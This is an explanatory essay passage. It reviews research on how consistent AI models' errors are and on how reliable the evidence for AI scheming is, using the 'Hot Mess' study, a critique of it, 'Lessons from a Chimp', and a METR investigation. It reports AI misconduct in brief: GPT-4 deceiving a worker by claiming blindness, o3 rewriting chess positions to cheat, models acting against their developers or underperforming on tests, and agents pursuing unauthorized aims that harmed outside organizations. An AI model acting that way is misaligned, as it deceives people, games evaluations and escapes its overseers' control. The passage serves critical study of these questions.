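Another way to study coherence is to check whether a model makes the same mistake each time. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) used measured errors to test the idea behind Sohl-Dickstein's earlier ranking of creatures, institutions and AI models, which was based on opinions.

They gave a model the same question at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts. Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the correct one. Variance is how much its answers differ from their own average. When researchers measure error by squaring the distance from the correct answer, the two parts add up exactly:

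Average error = bias² + variance

The researchers define "error-incoherence" as the share of a model's error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model always gives the same wrong answer, and 1 if its answers are scattered but right on average.

Suppose two models estimate a number whose true value is 100, and each gives its two answers equally often:

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
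| Answers | 84 or 96 | 96 or 102 |
| Average answer | 90 | 99 |
| Bias² | 100 | 1 |
| Variance | 36 | 9 |
| Average error | 136 | 10 |
| Share due to variance | 26% | 90% |

The larger model's answers are closer to the truth and closer to each other than the smaller model's. But its error-incoherence is much higher, because its bias fell proportionally more than its variance.

The models in the study included Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. They answered science and general-knowledge questions, repaired software and responded to questions about AI safety. (For multiple-choice questions, the researchers used a related formula based on probabilities.)

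The clearest result was that variance made up more of the error on questions that led models to reason longer and on tasks that took more actions. Such questions were usually harder, but difficulty can't fully explain the result, because among attempts at the same question, those with longer reasoning had more inconsistent errors, though they were about equally accurate.

The results for model size were mixed. In the Qwen3 family, larger models made fewer errors overall, and their remaining errors on easy questions were more consistent. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed about the same or rose with size, but this trend was noisy. In another test, small models learned to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical surface. The larger ones learned which point to move toward more quickly than they learned to reach it reliably.

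Letting a model check its work or combine several answers can make its errors less incoherent. Larger reasoning budgets slightly reduced error-incoherence in most models. When several answers from o4-mini were averaged, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers. In the example above, averaging nine answers from the larger model would cut its variance from 9 to 1 and its error from 10 to 2. Ant colonies also gain from combining many separate judgements. But as the researchers point out, an agent acting in the world often can't try again.

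### What inconsistent errors say about goals

Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. The essay *Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* replies that error-incoherence has little to do with whether a system pursues goals. By this measure, a rock that never responds to anything would count as perfectly coherent. A highly capable model that almost always did what it was aiming at and made only tiny, random mistakes would count as extremely incoherent, because nearly all of its error would come from variance.

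The essay also objects to treating bias as a sign of a wrong goal. A small model that consistently gets an answer wrong may not know how to get it right. The essay further argues that the paper emphasizes the few cases in which larger models' errors were more inconsistent, even though error-incoherence stayed the same or fell with size in most experiments.

These criticisms are convincing. In a reply to the essay, one of the researchers agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing had overstated what the results mean for alignment. He suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name and pointed out that the team had not studied whether the errors within a single run fit together. This matters because a model could persistently pursue one unwanted goal in one run and a different one in the next. Its errors would vary between runs, but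 each run could still do serious damage.

The study provides good evidence that errors become less predictable as reasoning gets longer. The errors it measures most resemble those of Ben, who wanted the same things as Anna but often gave the wrong answer. Such mistakes can make an agent less effective without showing that its goals have changed. The researchers acknowledge that their method works only when the right answer is known, and that consistent errors could dominate if developers reward the wrong thing in training.

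### What the apes can teach AI researchers

None of these tests shows that a model has a lasting goal of its own. Reports of AI "scheming" (secretly pursuing goals that people didn't intend) would be stronger evidence if they were reliable. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on scheming with attempts to teach apes language in the 1960s and 1970s.

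A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs, and on first seeing a swan she signed "water bird". Her admirers took this as a new phrase, but they recorded the most impressive moments and didn't work out how often such combinations would occur by chance. The psychologist Herbert Terrace hoped for similar results from his own chimpanzee, Nim, whose longest sequence had 16 signs, mostly repeated requests for an orange. When Terrace studied recordings of the sessions, he found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim. Much of the rest could be explained by Nim producing signs until he got food or a tickle.

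Anecdotes about AI can mislead in the same way. In a famous story, GPT-4 hired a worker online and pretended to be blind so that the worker would solve a puzzle meant to keep out computer programs. Summerfield and colleagues point out that a researcher suggested the website and operated it for the model. Without a full transcript, nobody can tell how much of the plan the model came up with.

Another problem is that some experiments lack controls. In some, a model is given one goal, then learns that its developers want something else, and sometimes acts against them. The researchers suggest comparing this with a harmless version, in which a model is told to recommend one dessert, then learns that another is better. If its choice of dessert is just as inconsistent, the original result may show only that models handle conflicting instructions inconsistently. Similarly, a model that underperforms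 on a test after being told to do so has followed an instruction.

Summerfield and colleagues leave open the possibility that AI can scheme, and they accept some of the evidence. They think it is fair to say that the model o3 often cheats at chess, because it tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74% of games. They are more doubtful about claims that a model "pretends" or "wants" something, since the same model can play many characters, as an actor can play a gangster on stage without being one at home.

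In several incidents in 2026, AI agents pursued aims that nobody had authorized. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 700 agents took part in one of them. The harm to outside organizations makes such cases harder to dismiss as role play. But to estimate how often agents behave this way, researchers also need to count the runs in which agents had a similar opportunity and stayed within their instructions.
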